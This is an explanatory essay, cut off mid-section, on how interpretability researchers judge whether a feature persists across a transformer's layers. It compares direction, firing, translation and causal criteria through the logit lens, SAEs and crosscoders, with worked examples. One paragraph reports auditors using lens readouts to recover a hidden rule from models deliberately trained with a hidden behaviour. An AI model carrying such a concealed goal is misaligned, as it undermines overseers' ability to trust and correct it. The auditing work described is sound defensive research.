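# What It Means for a Feature to Stay the Same Across the Layers of a Neural Network

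## The question and the concepts it needs

A deep neural network processes its input in a series of steps called layers. Each layer produces a new internal state, which is a long list of numbers, or vector. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs, search these states for features, which are properties of the input or of the computation that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". They often report that a feature appears at an early layer and persists through many later ones. To claim this, they need a standard for deciding whether what they found at layer 5 and what they found at layer 20 are the same feature. Researchers use several standards, and can reach opposite conclusions about the same network depending on which they choose.

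### The residual stream

Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. Each layer consists of an attention part, which moves information between positions, followed by an MLP part (for multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back, so that

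h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

where h(l) is the state after layer l and F covers everything the next layer computes, including what its attention part fetches from other positions. The running total h is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, unroll the formula: the stream at any layer equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the attention and MLP parts so far.

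This picture goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Whatever one layer adds to the stream stays there until a later layer adds something that cancels it. Without cancellation, a feature written at layer 5 would still be in the stream at layer 20 as the same vector. But space in the stream is scarce. An MLP part typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads free up room by reading a vector and writing its negative. A layer that can delete a vector can also write the same information back as a different vector.

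Each part of a layer normalises the stream before reading it, rescaling the vector to a standard size. For a given input this is close to a linear operation with one overall scaling factor, so it mostly changes how strongly a feature comes through, and analyses of direction usually leave it out. The individual coordinates of the stream have no special meaning in theory, because rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that reads or writes it to match, would give the same model. (In practice some coordinates do stand out, and Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, provisionally attribute this to the optimiser that trains the network.) The rotation has to be the same at every layer because the layers add to one running sum, which is also why it makes sense to compare a vector at layer 5 with one at layer 20.

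Some recent models use hyper-connections, which widen the stream into several parallel streams and mix them between layers (Li, Zhang and colleagues, *GHC*, 2026). The models described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) use a variant. Nearly all the work on persistence has studied models with a single stream.

### Directions, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the stream. The state is then approximately a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength on the current token. Barez and colleagues treat this assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Known exceptions include the days of the week, which some models represent in a circle.

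Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Dividing by the lengths makes the result depend only on direction. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and -1 when they point in opposite directions.

A space with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand mutually perpendicular directions. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than that by using directions that are not all perpendicular. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example with three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, with strength t, then reading along its own direction gives t and reading along each of the others gives -t/2. Setting negative readings to zero recovers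 all three values. If all three features are active at equal strength, their vectors sum to zero, which is the same result as when no feature is active. Superposition is therefore useful when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. That large language models work this way is still a hypothesis, though many of the field's methods depend on it.

The main tool for finding such directions without knowing in advance what to look for is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Researchers record a layer's state h on a great many tokens and train a small network to compress and rebuild it:

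z = σ(Uh + b), and ĥ = Dz + c

The encoder (U, b and the nonlinear function σ) turns the state h into a list z of activation values, usually much longer than h. The decoder (D and c) rebuilds the state as ĥ from those values. Standard training minimises the squared error between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the size of the entries of z, which pushes most entries to zero on any given token. Each entry of z is called a latent. A latent fires when its value is above zero, and its column in D, called its decoder direction, is the vector it then contributes to ĥ.

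A latent is a candidate for a feature, but it may not be one. The experimenter chooses how many latents an SAE has. Shi and colleagues mention a dictionary of 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, of which roughly 12 million ever fired. They also mention a warning from the makers of another large collection that finding 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

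### Why sameness needs a criterion

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) states the linear hypothesis separately for each layer, writing a layer's activation as a sum of that layer's own feature directions, weighted by that layer's own strengths. The formula doesn't connect any feature in layer 5 with a feature in layer 20. An SAE trained on one layer doesn't connect them either, because its training uses only that layer's activations.

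In SAEs for all 32 layers of the language model Llama 3.1, *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) found more than 150 features whose descriptions mention coffee. Three of them, at different layers, had exactly the same description, "references to coffee", but had different effects when used for steering (adding a feature's vector to the activations to change what the model does). This raises the question of whether they are one feature or three.

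The word "feature" is part of the difficulty. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use it both for something inside the model, such as a direction, and for something in the input, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the internal item the vehicle of a representation and what it stands for its content. The three coffee features may share a content, but they have three vehicles, one at each layer. So the features can be the same in content even if their vehicles, the vectors, have nothing in common, just as the English "coffee" and the Finnish "kahvi" mean the same drink.

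Another distinction, independent of the previous one, is between resemblance and descent. A vector at layer 20 can resemble a vector at layer 5 without deriving from it, just as two copies of a newspaper match but are separate objects. It can also derive from the earlier vector without resembling it, as a repainted car is still the same car. The word "persists" suggests descent, but many methods measure only resemblance.

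Four criteria have grown up around the available tools:

- Same direction: the two vectors point nearly the same way, with a cosine above some threshold. The logit lens, which reads intermediate states with the network's final output matrix, relies on this.
- Same firing: the two are active on the same tokens, whatever their directions. Crosscoders, which are sparse dictionaries spanning several layers, build it in.
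- Same after translation: a map that carries states at the earlier layer to states at the later one also carries the first direction to the second. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens supply such maps.
- Same causal line: the later one is active because the earlier one was. Cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read one layer and write to that layer and all later ones, aim at this.

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) explicitly contrasts direction with firing when it compares its crosscoder with an earlier method that fitted one dictionary of fixed directions to all layers. The direction and translation criteria test vehicles. Firing gives indirect evidence about content, because two things that respond to the same inputs plausibly stand for the same property. Only the causal criterion concerns whether one feature descends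 from another.

### A rotation in two dimensions

The criteria can lead to different conclusions even in a stream with two dimensions and two features. In one example, feature a has the direction (1, 0) at layer 5 and feature b has the direction (0, 1). At layer 6, a has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and b has the direction (-0.8, 0.6). All four vectors have length 1, and the two directions are perpendicular at each layer. From layer 5 to layer 6, the pair rotates by about 53 degrees.

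Because layers only add, this turn takes work. If a is active with strength 1, the state after layer 5 is (1, 0), and layer 6 has to add

(0.6, 0.8) - (1, 0) = (-0.4, 0.8)

It removes part of the old vector and writes a new component at right angles to it. The added vector has a length of about 0.89, nearly the length of the feature. If layer 6 had added nothing, a would have stayed at (1, 0).

Under the direction criterion with a threshold of 0.7, a at layer 5 and a at layer 6 count as different features, because the cosine between their directions is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. The same is true of b. Worse, the cosine between b at layer 5 and a at layer 6 is 0 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the criterion matches b with a. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would accept the correct match, but the wrong one would still have a higher cosine.

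Under the firing criterion, a is the same feature at both layers. Take a token on which a has strength 3 and b is absent. The state is (3, 0) at layer 5 and (1.8, 2.4) at layer 6. Projecting the layer-6 state onto a's layer-6 direction gives 1.8 × 0.6 + 2.4 × 0.8 = 3, and projecting it onto b's layer-6 direction gives 0. Both strengths match their layer-5 values, as they would on any other token.

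The translation criterion gives the same result. Fitting a linear map to pairs of states from the two layers recovers the rotation, which takes (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8). The rotation loses no information, since rotating back restores the earlier state exactly.

So far the causal criterion agrees with firing and translation: delete a at layer 5, and layer 6 has nothing to turn, so a is missing there as well. But change the wiring. Suppose that one attention head in layer 6 deletes the old vector by adding (-1, 0), while another fetches the same property from an earlier token and writes it as (0.6, 0.8). The two additions sum to (-0.4, 0.8), exactly as before. If the two sources always agree, every state at both layers is what it was, on every text. The cosine is still 0.6, the firing still matches and the fitted map is still the rotation. Delete a at layer 5 in this network, however, and it appears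 at layer 6 at full strength, because layer 6 never depended on it. The causal verdict has changed from "same" to "different", and no amount of recorded activations could have revealed why. (A map built from derivatives, which record how layer 6 responds to small changes at layer 5, would register the difference. A map fitted to observed states does not.)

### What hangs on the answer

The share of features that persist from one layer to the next depends on the threshold for calling two features a match. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) tracked SAE features between neighbouring layers of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and counted two features as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.3. It found that 86.8% of the features at the first layer had no match at the second, while at later transitions 60 to 70% had one. In the rotation above,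 feature a has a match at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.7, even though the network is the same.

The answer also affects circuits, the diagrams that researchers draw of how features cause one another. Lindsey and colleagues imagine two features that are present over five successive layers and combine to form a third, which is present over the last three of them. With a separate SAE at each layer, the diagram needs 13 nodes and many arrows, most of which show only a feature causing itself one layer later. If a feature that persists across layers counts as a single feature, the diagram needs only three nodes. This smaller diagram is far easier to read, but Lindsey and colleagues warn that the causal relationships it shows probably differ from those in the underlying model.

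A probe is a simple readout trained to detect a property in one layer's state. Steering vectors also usually come from one layer, and neither may work at another. If the layer-5 direction of a, (1, 0), is used as a probe at layer 6 on the token where a has strength 3, it gives 1.8, while the layer-5 probe for b gives 2.4, although b is absent. Adding (1, 0) at layer 6 amounts to adding 0.6 of a and subtracting 0.8 of b, so it suppresses b more than it promotes a. Real directions may turn less than this. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes representations as dependent on the layer but also cites evidence that some directions keep their meaning from one layer to another. Even when a feature's direction stays the same, removing the feature requires knowing whether later layers carry it forward or compute it again. Deleting a once at layer 5 is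 enough in the first case, but a comes back in the second.

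## Same direction, same feature

The argument for judging sameness by direction starts with the residual stream, which layers only add to. If no later layer cancels a vector, it keeps its direction, so every later layer can read it in the same way.

### An address in the stream

Suppose that layer 5 writes the vector d with strength s. The state at layer 20 is then s·d plus everything else in the stream. A neuron in layer 20 reads that state by taking its dot product with an input vector r of its own, and gets

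s (r · d) + r · (everything else)

The first term does not involve layers 6 to 19, so a neuron in layer 7 with the same r would get the same contribution from the feature. Elhage and colleagues use this to measure how strongly two layers are connected, whether they are adjacent or thirty layers apart. They multiply the later layer's input weights by the earlier layer's output weights and call the product virtual weights. Any later layer that has learned to read from the direction d can use the feature.

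To change the feature's direction, a layer has to write an extra vector, as in the two-dimensional rotation above, and every later component that reads the feature then has to use the new direction. Common training methods also penalise large weights, which discourages unnecessary rewriting.

The same direction can even be used across the whole network. A token's starting vector enters the residual stream before the first layer, and the unembedding, the fixed matrix that turns the final state into a score for every token, reads the stream after the last layer. Elhage and colleagues found that this direct path often helps to encode which word tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack", though their models had at most two layers.

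### The logit lens

In 2020 the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist put shared addresses to the test in GPT-2, with a method now known as the logit lens. The unembedding holds one direction for each token in the vocabulary. A model normally uses it once, at the end. The logit lens uses it after any layer:

1. Take the state h at the chosen layer and token position.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation to it.
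3. Take the dot product of the result with each token's direction in the unembedding. This gives every token a score, or logit.
4. Rank the tokens by score, or convert the scores into probabilities.

At the last layer these steps must reproduce the model's real output exactly, and *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) checks this on every prompt. At earlier layers they leave out the updates that later layers add. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the model's output as the unembedding of the sum of h and these updates, which the logit lens sets to zero. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, have since given this shortcut a formal basis, as one case of a general method that splits a model's computation into explicit paths from input to output and a remainder.

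*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) points out that the lens also assumes all layers use the same coordinates. The lens uses one fixed vector for "Paris" at every layer, which is the last layer's direction for "Paris". If "Paris" ranks high at layers 10 and 30, the lens has found that same direction at both.

The rotation example shows what happens when the assumption fails. Suppose layer 6 is the last layer, and the unembedding vectors of two tokens point along the layer-6 directions of a, (0.6, 0.8), and b, (-0.8, 0.6). When only b is active, with strength 3, the state at layer 5 is (0, 3). The lens gives a's token a score of 2.4 and b's token 1.8, so it ranks a's token first even though a is inactive.

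The lens mostly worked on GPT-2. Belrose and colleagues summarise nostalgebraist's result as a roughly monotonic convergence on the final answer, layer by layer. Wrong guesses in the middle layers were often sensible, such as "enormous" as the word to follow "GPT-3, an". But when a text repeated an earlier phrase that ended in "plasma", the word became the top guess only in the very last layers, although information about it must have been present in some form all along. A network could rotate its whole state at every layer and still compute the same outputs, but the lens would then produce gibberish. The sensible guesses are therefore evidence that GPT-2 keeps many directions fixed across layers.

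The lens worked less well on other models. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that it failed on the GPT-Neo family, and tried to fix this by running the state through the model's last layer before unembedding. Even with this change, no interpretable prediction appears before layer 21 in an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B shown by Belrose and colleagues. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens often ranked the input token first in more than half the layers. It also systematically favoured some tokens. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average distribution over the vocabulary differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits.

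Not all of these failures count against the direction criterion. Belrose and colleagues offer several explanations. Later layers may add updates whose average is far from zero, in which case the lens lacks a constant that the unembedding relies on, even if every feature keeps its direction. A few coordinates with very high variance, which they call rogue dimensions, appear at some layers and not at others and can dominate the readout. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4. When Belrose and colleagues removed them, the covariance of the states (the pattern of which directions vary, and how much) still drifted steadily with depth. This is better evidence that directions change, but it is indirect, because the covariance also shifts when features grow stronger or weaker along fixed directions. A defender of the criterion could count the input-token readout in BLOOM and OPT-125M as a success,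 because in a model that uses one matrix both to embed and to unembed, a starting vector that stayed in the stream would produce that readout.

### How researchers rate the lens now

Researchers still use the logit lens widely, mainly on late layers. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls its output highly informative for the final third of a network and often gibberish before that. In the 28-layer model that *Semantic Gravity Wells* studied, the logit-lens probability of a target word stayed near zero through layer 21 and differed between successes and failures only after that. A near-zero reading can mean either that the model has not yet computed the feature or that it holds the feature in a direction the last layer does not use.

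*Darkness Visible* (2026) gives some idea of how much each explanation contributes. It compared the logit lens with the tuned lens, which applies a learned map to the state before unembedding it, on 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model. The logit lens ranked the correct token first 3.0% of the time at the first layer and 10.8% at the seventh, compared with 9.0% and 19.0% for the tuned lens. Both reached 39.0% at the last layer. At the seventh layer, then, translation recovers about 8 of the 28 points between the logit lens and the model's final accuracy. The tuned lens does not recover the other 20, which suggests that most of the shortfall comes from computation that happens in later layers.

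For some purposes the difference hardly matters. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced the logit lens with tuned lenses in an exploratory check with a single random seed, and saw no significant effect on its results. On GPT-2, where the logit lens was introduced, the forum post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* found that the plain logit lens beat the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested, even though the Jacobian lens corrects for changes between layers. The post also warns about early layers, because part of the lens's score comes from a constant that favours frequent tokens. Subtracting that constant worsened the logit lens's rank at the first layer from 43 to 910.

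When the lens finds something, the result tends to hold up. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared the lens with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a state into a second prompt and has the model describe its content in words. Both methods were used to test whether the state at a given step of the model's reasoning already matched the correct answer, and they agreed on about 75% of 8,864 steps. At middle layers, every disagreement was a match that Patchscopes found and the lens missed.

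Auditors have also found the lens useful on models trained to have a hidden behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes a case study in which retraining made one such model more capable and its output more natural. An auditing system then recovered the model's hidden rule from lens readouts with an accuracy of 0.76, up from 0.56 before retraining. The researchers had expected more capable models to be harder to audit.

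None of this shows that a model uses what the lens decodes. Barez and colleagues call the method fundamentally correlational and say the decoded tokens are at most information one could recover from the state. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never rank first.

### One dictionary for all layers

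The logit lens can only look for features that have a token of their own. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, applied the direction criterion to features that nobody had named in advance. They pooled the states from all 12 layers of BERT, an early language model, and fitted a single sparse dictionary to the whole collection:

x = Φα + ε

Here x is a state from any layer, the columns of Φ are directions, α lists their strengths (none negative, most zero) and ε is noise. Yun and colleagues reasoned that one set of directions should serve for all layers, because each layer's output is a sum of everything earlier layers added. Φ is the same at every layer, so latent 30 has the same direction at layer 2 as at layer 4 by construction, though its strength can differ. Lindsey and colleagues write that, as far as they know, Yun and colleagues' work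 was the first to track features across layers without choosing them beforehand.

Yun and colleagues averaged each latent's 1,000 largest strengths at every layer to see where the latent matters. The curves were fairly smooth. They concluded that a strong feature from the early layers lasts to the end, though its weight slowly decays as other features join it.

The same curves could also come from a feature that changes direction across layers. A dictionary with fixed directions cannot represent this as a single feature. As the feature rotates away from one column of Φ and towards another, the first column's strength falls smoothly and the second's rises smoothly, so one feature looks like two. The curves alone are not enough to distinguish this from a feature that keeps its direction and fades.

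Their own examples also show the opposite problem, where the direction stays the same but goes from marking a word to marking one sense of it. At layer 0, latent 30 responds most strongly to "left" in all its senses, including "left wing" and "left hand". At layer 2, most of the top examples use "left" to mean departing, and at layer 4 all of them do. By then, the strength of this latent alone separates the verb from other uses with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5%, about as well as a version of BERT trained for the task.

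Other latents change more. One marks unit conversions, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". That pattern accounts for none of its top 200 examples at layers 4 and 6, 64.5% at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10. At the lower layers, numbers and parentheses activate it. A latent for spans of years, by contrast, fits its description in 95 to 97% of cases at all four layers. A latent can therefore keep the same direction while its content stays stable, narrows or is largely replaced. The unit-conversion feature is present from layer 4 if features are identified by direction, but only from layer 8 if they are identified by what they represent.

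### Coordinates that stand out in every layer

Yun and colleagues also tried the simplest directions, the individual coordinates of BERT's states, and found no clear meaning in them. Some coordinates still have a special role in the network. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) looked for them in the attention weights of 11 models. Each attention part reads from the stream through three matrices (query, key and value) and writes to it through a fourth (output). For every coordinate, they measured the size of the weights that connect it to each matrix, and flagged the coordinate if that size was more than four standard deviations above average.

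In LLaMA-2-7B, whose residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, the output matrix has unusually large weights for coordinate 1512 in all 32 layers. The query matrix does too for coordinate 2533. RoBERTa also has such a coordinate in all 12 of its layers. Chance does not explain this repetition. If the sizes followed a bell curve, some coordinate would exceed the threshold for "unusually large" in about one matrix out of eight, but the same coordinate would almost never exceed it in all 32 layers.

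Coordinate 1512 meets the direction criterion at every layer, but that doesn't show that it carries the same feature throughout the model. A coordinate axis always has a cosine of 1 with itself, whatever the network does with it. The large output weights show that every attention part can write strongly to this coordinate, but not what it writes. The coordinate might represent punctuation at layer 3 and the language of the text at layer 30. Dewage and colleagues worked from the weights alone, without recording which inputs drive the coordinate, and they call such coordinates only "candidate" channels. They also suggest that channels of this kind carry features that attention layers update repeatedly. If so, we should expect the coordinate's content to change across layers.

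In superposition, many features also have a component along any given axis, so a heavily used coordinate may belong to many features, or to none if it is a by-product of the optimiser like the standout coordinates described earlier. Dewage and colleagues showed that attention depends on the large-scale structure of its weights, because Mistral-7B fell close to chance on three benchmarks when they removed that structure, but they did not remove coordinate 1512 by itself. Calling it a persistent feature, rather than just a persistent coordinate, would require evidence that it responds to the same property at each layer, or at least that later layers use what earlier ones write there.

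### The chain problem

Most claims of persistence start from comparisons between neighbouring layers. A researcher matches a direction at layer 5 with one at layer 6, then matches that one with another at layer 7, and so on, and treats them all as one feature. The first and last directions may have little in common, even if every neighbouring pair matches closely.

If a feature's directions at neighbouring layers always have a cosine of 0.9, the feature turns about 26 degrees at each step. If it keeps turning the same way in one plane, the angles add up to about 103 degrees after four steps. If each turn is in a new random direction, it is almost perpendicular to all the previous turns, because the space has thousands of dimensions. The cosines then multiply, so after four steps the first and last directions have a cosine of about 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, which is an angle of about 49 degrees.

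| Steps from the starting layer | Steady rotation in one plane | Independent random turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| 4 | -0.23 | 0.66 |

If four neighbouring matches each have a cosine of 0.9, the cosine between the first and last directions can be anywhere from -0.23 to 1. It is lowest when the feature rotates steadily, and it is 1 when the feature turns back and ends where it began. Looser matches guarantee even less. At 0.3, the threshold from the GPT-2 Small study described earlier, two random turns bring the cosine down to 0.09.

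Treating features as the same when their directions are similar enough creates a logical problem as well as a practical one. Identity is transitive: if A is the same thing as B, and B is the same thing as C, then A is the same thing as C. Similarity above a threshold is not transitive. Chaining the matches from layer to layer restores transitivity but can give absurd results. Suppose features a and b start at right angles and rotate together by 26 degrees per layer. After four steps, a has a cosine of about 0.97 with b's original direction and about -0.24 with its own. The chain follows a correctly, but comparing directions only at the first and last layers would identify it as b.

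One reply open to defenders of the criterion is to demand closer matches. To keep a cosine of 0.7 between the first and last of 32 layers, the cosine between neighbouring layers must be about 0.989 if the direction turns randomly at each layer, or about 0.9997 if it rotates steadily. Directions from separately trained dictionaries seldom agree that well even when nothing has changed, so a threshold this strict would also reject genuine matches.

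The same imprecision also helps defend the criterion, because it can make a fixed direction appear to drift. Suppose a feature never moves, and each layer's dictionary recovers its direction with a small independent error, at a cosine of 0.95 to the truth. Any two of the recovered directions will then have a cosine of about 0.9, whether they come from adjacent layers or from opposite ends of the network. A cosine of 0.9 between neighbouring layers therefore does not prove drift. Comparing distant layers directly can distinguish drift from error, since these errors do not build up with distance and real turns usually do.

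A weaker claim is that a feature persists over a span of layers, such as 8 to 11, which requires every pair of layers in the span to pass the test, not just neighbours. If the direction turns randomly, with a similarity of 0.9 between neighbouring layers, and the threshold is 0.7, such a span covers four layers. If the direction rotates steadily, it covers two. Spans can overlap, so layers 5 to 8 may form one and layers 8 to 11 another, even though layers 5 and 11 fail to match, at 0.53. A single answer requires picking a reference layer and comparing every other layer with it. The logit lens uses the last layer as its reference, which helps explain why it works best near the end.

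Because layers add to what is already there, a feature's cosine with its original vector d can fall without d being lost. Suppose that d has length 1, and that each layer leaves it alone and adds a vector at right angles to d and to all earlier additions, so that the feature's total vector grows by a factor of 1/0.9 each time. Neighbouring cosines are then 0.9, and the cosine after four steps is 0.66, the same as with random turns. But the total vector is now 1.52 times as long, and its component along d is still 1. Apart from the effect of normalisation, a later layer that reads along d still receives the same signal. This process cannot produce a negative cosine, which requires some later layer to add a vector that points partly against d.

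## Same firing, same feature

Under the firing criterion, a feature can change direction at every layer, as in the rotation example, and still count as the same feature as long as its directions are active on the same tokens, ideally with matching strengths.

The most direct way to apply this is to train a separate SAE at each layer and compare when the latents fire. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) did this for GPT-2 Small in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, using 24,576 latents per layer and 10 million tokens of text. For every pair of latents in neighbouring layers, they computed the correlation between their activation strengths and the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both latents fire divided by the number on which at least one does. In one chain, each of the first six layers has a latent for panic whose correlation with the next latent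 in the chain is 0.96 to 0.99. They also briefly tried the cosine between decoder directions, but found it less useful.

Comparing activity can also correct a wrong label. A language model had labeled one latent at the first layer "words related to padding or cushioning". The matching latent at the next layer, whose activity had a correlation of 0.99 with the first, had a different label. Checking the tokens showed that the first latent simply fired on "pad" and "pads".

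The criterion still needs a threshold. Balcells and colleagues chose a correlation of 0.95 after judging pairs by hand. At that threshold, more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to 80% in the later layers. Matching features between neighbouring layers also brings back a milder form of the chain problem. If each latent shares 95% of its tokens with the next, the first and the sixth are guaranteed to share only 75%.

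### One set of strengths for all layers

A crosscoder avoids the chain by giving each latent a single strength per token, which applies to every layer. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in 2024. If h_l is the state at layer l on some token, the crosscoder computes the list of strengths

f = ReLU(Σ_l E_l h_l + b)

and rebuilds each layer's state as

ĥ_l = D_l f + c_l

Each layer has its own encoder matrix E_l. The crosscoder adds up what all the encoders contribute, and ReLU then sets negative totals to zero. Each layer also has its own decoder matrix D_l, so latent i has a separate decoder direction d_i,l at every layer, and nothing requires these directions to be alike. Training minimises

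Σ_l ‖h_l − ĥ_l‖² + λ Σ_i f_i Σ_l ‖d_i,l‖

The first term is the reconstruction error over all layers. The second penalizes each active latent by its activation strength times the summed lengths of its decoder vectors, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

In the rotation example, one crosscoder latent can represent feature a, with decoder direction (1, 0) at layer 5 and (0.6, 0.8) at layer 6. Its encoder can measure a's strength at each layer and average the two readings. When only a is active, with strength 3, the states are (3, 0) and (1.8, 2.4). Each layer contributes 1.5 to the latent's value, and the decoders reconstruct both states exactly. When only b is active, with strength 3, the states are (0, 3) and (-2.4, 1.8), and both readings are zero. The crosscoder therefore distinguishes a from b, which the direction criterion matched.

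The penalty on this latent is 3 × (1 + 1) = 6, the same as the combined penalty for two single-layer SAEs. If the penalty instead used the length of the two decoder vectors joined end to end, it would be 3 × √2, or about 4.2, and a latent that spans several layers would have a lower penalty than separate ones. Lindsey and colleagues used the sum because it makes the loss comparable with that of SAEs and helps uncover layer-specific features. The penalty itself therefore doesn't favor latents that spread across layers, but the crosscoder still has an advantage because it needs one latent where the SAEs need two.

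The basic crosscoder is acausal, meaning that every latent may read from all layers and help reconstruct all of them. A latent's activation can therefore depend on something the model computes only at layer 15, even though the latent also has a decoder vector at layer 5. As a result, a long decoder vector at an early layer doesn't show that the model had already computed the feature there. In a weakly causal crosscoder, each latent reads from one layer and writes only to that layer and later ones, so it can't use later computation to reconstruct an earlier layer.

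McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released weakly causal crosscoders for four layers of each size of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. To save compute, they initialized the crosscoders from single-layer SAEs. Many latents at different layers represented much the same concept, so after picking a latent, they excluded the latents in later layers whose encoders aligned best with its decoder. They therefore used a direction test to set up a tool based on the firing criterion, although training then adjusts the result. They still list matching persistent features across neighbouring layers as an open problem.

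### What the first crosscoder found

Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss. But the SAEs did better for the same amount of training compute. Training a crosscoder with F latents takes as much compute as training 18 SAEs with F latents each, so the SAEs can have 18 times as many latents in total. At large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

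A weakly causal version was slightly more compute-efficient than the acausal one, but it needed three to four times as many latents to reach the same loss. Restricting each latent to a window of neighbouring layers didn't help much either. As the window grew from one layer to all 18, the loss moved fairly evenly from the SAEs' value to the full crosscoder's, so no window size stood out as the natural number of layers for a feature to span.

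The lower loss per latent is good evidence that much of what different layers represent rises and falls together, since otherwise one shared strength could not serve several layers. It is weaker evidence that a crosscoder captures what the model uses at each layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) examined a small acausal crosscoder on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. On a scale where 0 is equivalent to deleting an MLP part's output and 1 to leaving the model intact, the reconstruction scored above 0.9 on average at the first layer but only 0.13 at the last. (That crosscoder had only twice as many latents as the stream has dimensions, and a larger one might do better.)

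The lengths of a latent's decoder vectors show how strong it is at each layer. In a random sample of 50 latents, Lindsey and colleagues found that most peaked at one layer and weakened on both sides of it. Some stopped abruptly, but more declined gradually, and many had appreciably long decoder vectors at most or all layers. A gradual rise could mean that several layers compute the feature jointly, or that one layer produces it and the next amplifies it.

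Decoder directions were much more stable from layer to layer than chance would predict, but they drifted substantially, even across layers where the latent stayed strong. One latent kept nearly the same direction for as long as it was strong, another drifted about as fast as it faded, and a third persisted through the whole model while its direction changed rapidly. A test that identified features by direction would split the third latent into many features. Lindsey and colleagues, who present all of this as preliminary, conclude that the residual stream does not simply carry such features along unchanged.

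### Before and after an MLP

Another of their crosscoders suggests a possible source of the drift. Its encoders read only the residual stream just before an MLP, and its decoders reconstruct both that state and the MLP's output. The latents fall into three clear groups based on the relative lengths of their decoder vectors: those present only before the MLP, only in its output, or in both. Latents found only in the output appear to be newly computed by the MLP. One of them fires on words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs are latents that each fire on one such word in particular contexts.

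For the shared latents, the directions before the MLP and in its output were positively correlated on average, but the correlation was low and varied widely. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that MLPs pass on many features along a different axis without changing them nonlinearly. As in the earlier example of additions at right angles, a feature could drift this way without any layer erasing its original vector.

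The three groups may be less distinct than they look. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, studied crosscoders that compare two models instead of two layers, and traced a similar three-group pattern partly to the penalty on decoder lengths. A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose a feature always contributes a vector of length c at some layer, and the crosscoder writes a vector of length w in the same direction. That layer's share of the loss is

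(c − w)² + λw

which is smallest at w = c − λ/2, or at w = 0 if c is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a feature that fades over three layers from 1.0 to 0.5 to 0.15 gets decoder vectors of length 0.8, 0.3 and 0. In the decoder profile it ends at the second layer, but in the model it is still there at the third.

Minder and colleagues found many such cases between the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The crosscoder had marked 3,176 latents as exclusive to the chat model, but many of them also helped explain the base model's states. In some cases the penalty had shrunk the base decoder vector to zero. In others, different latents rebuilt the same information for the base model. Both problems nearly vanished when they trained with BatchTopK, which drops the penalty on length and keeps only the strongest latents across each batch of tokens.

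The same penalty, summed over layers in the 18-layer study, could make features there seem to last for fewer layers than they do. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to compare languages and historical periods, describes a control that might help. It trains a null crosscoder with the same data and settings to count the seemingly specific latents the procedure produces by itself, and requires the real crosscoder to have at least twice as many.

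### Which layers a latent depends on

Barez and colleagues describe crosscoder latents as able to capture patterns that persist through several layers. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, tested whether they do, using two measures for each latent. Norm coherence concerns where the latent writes:

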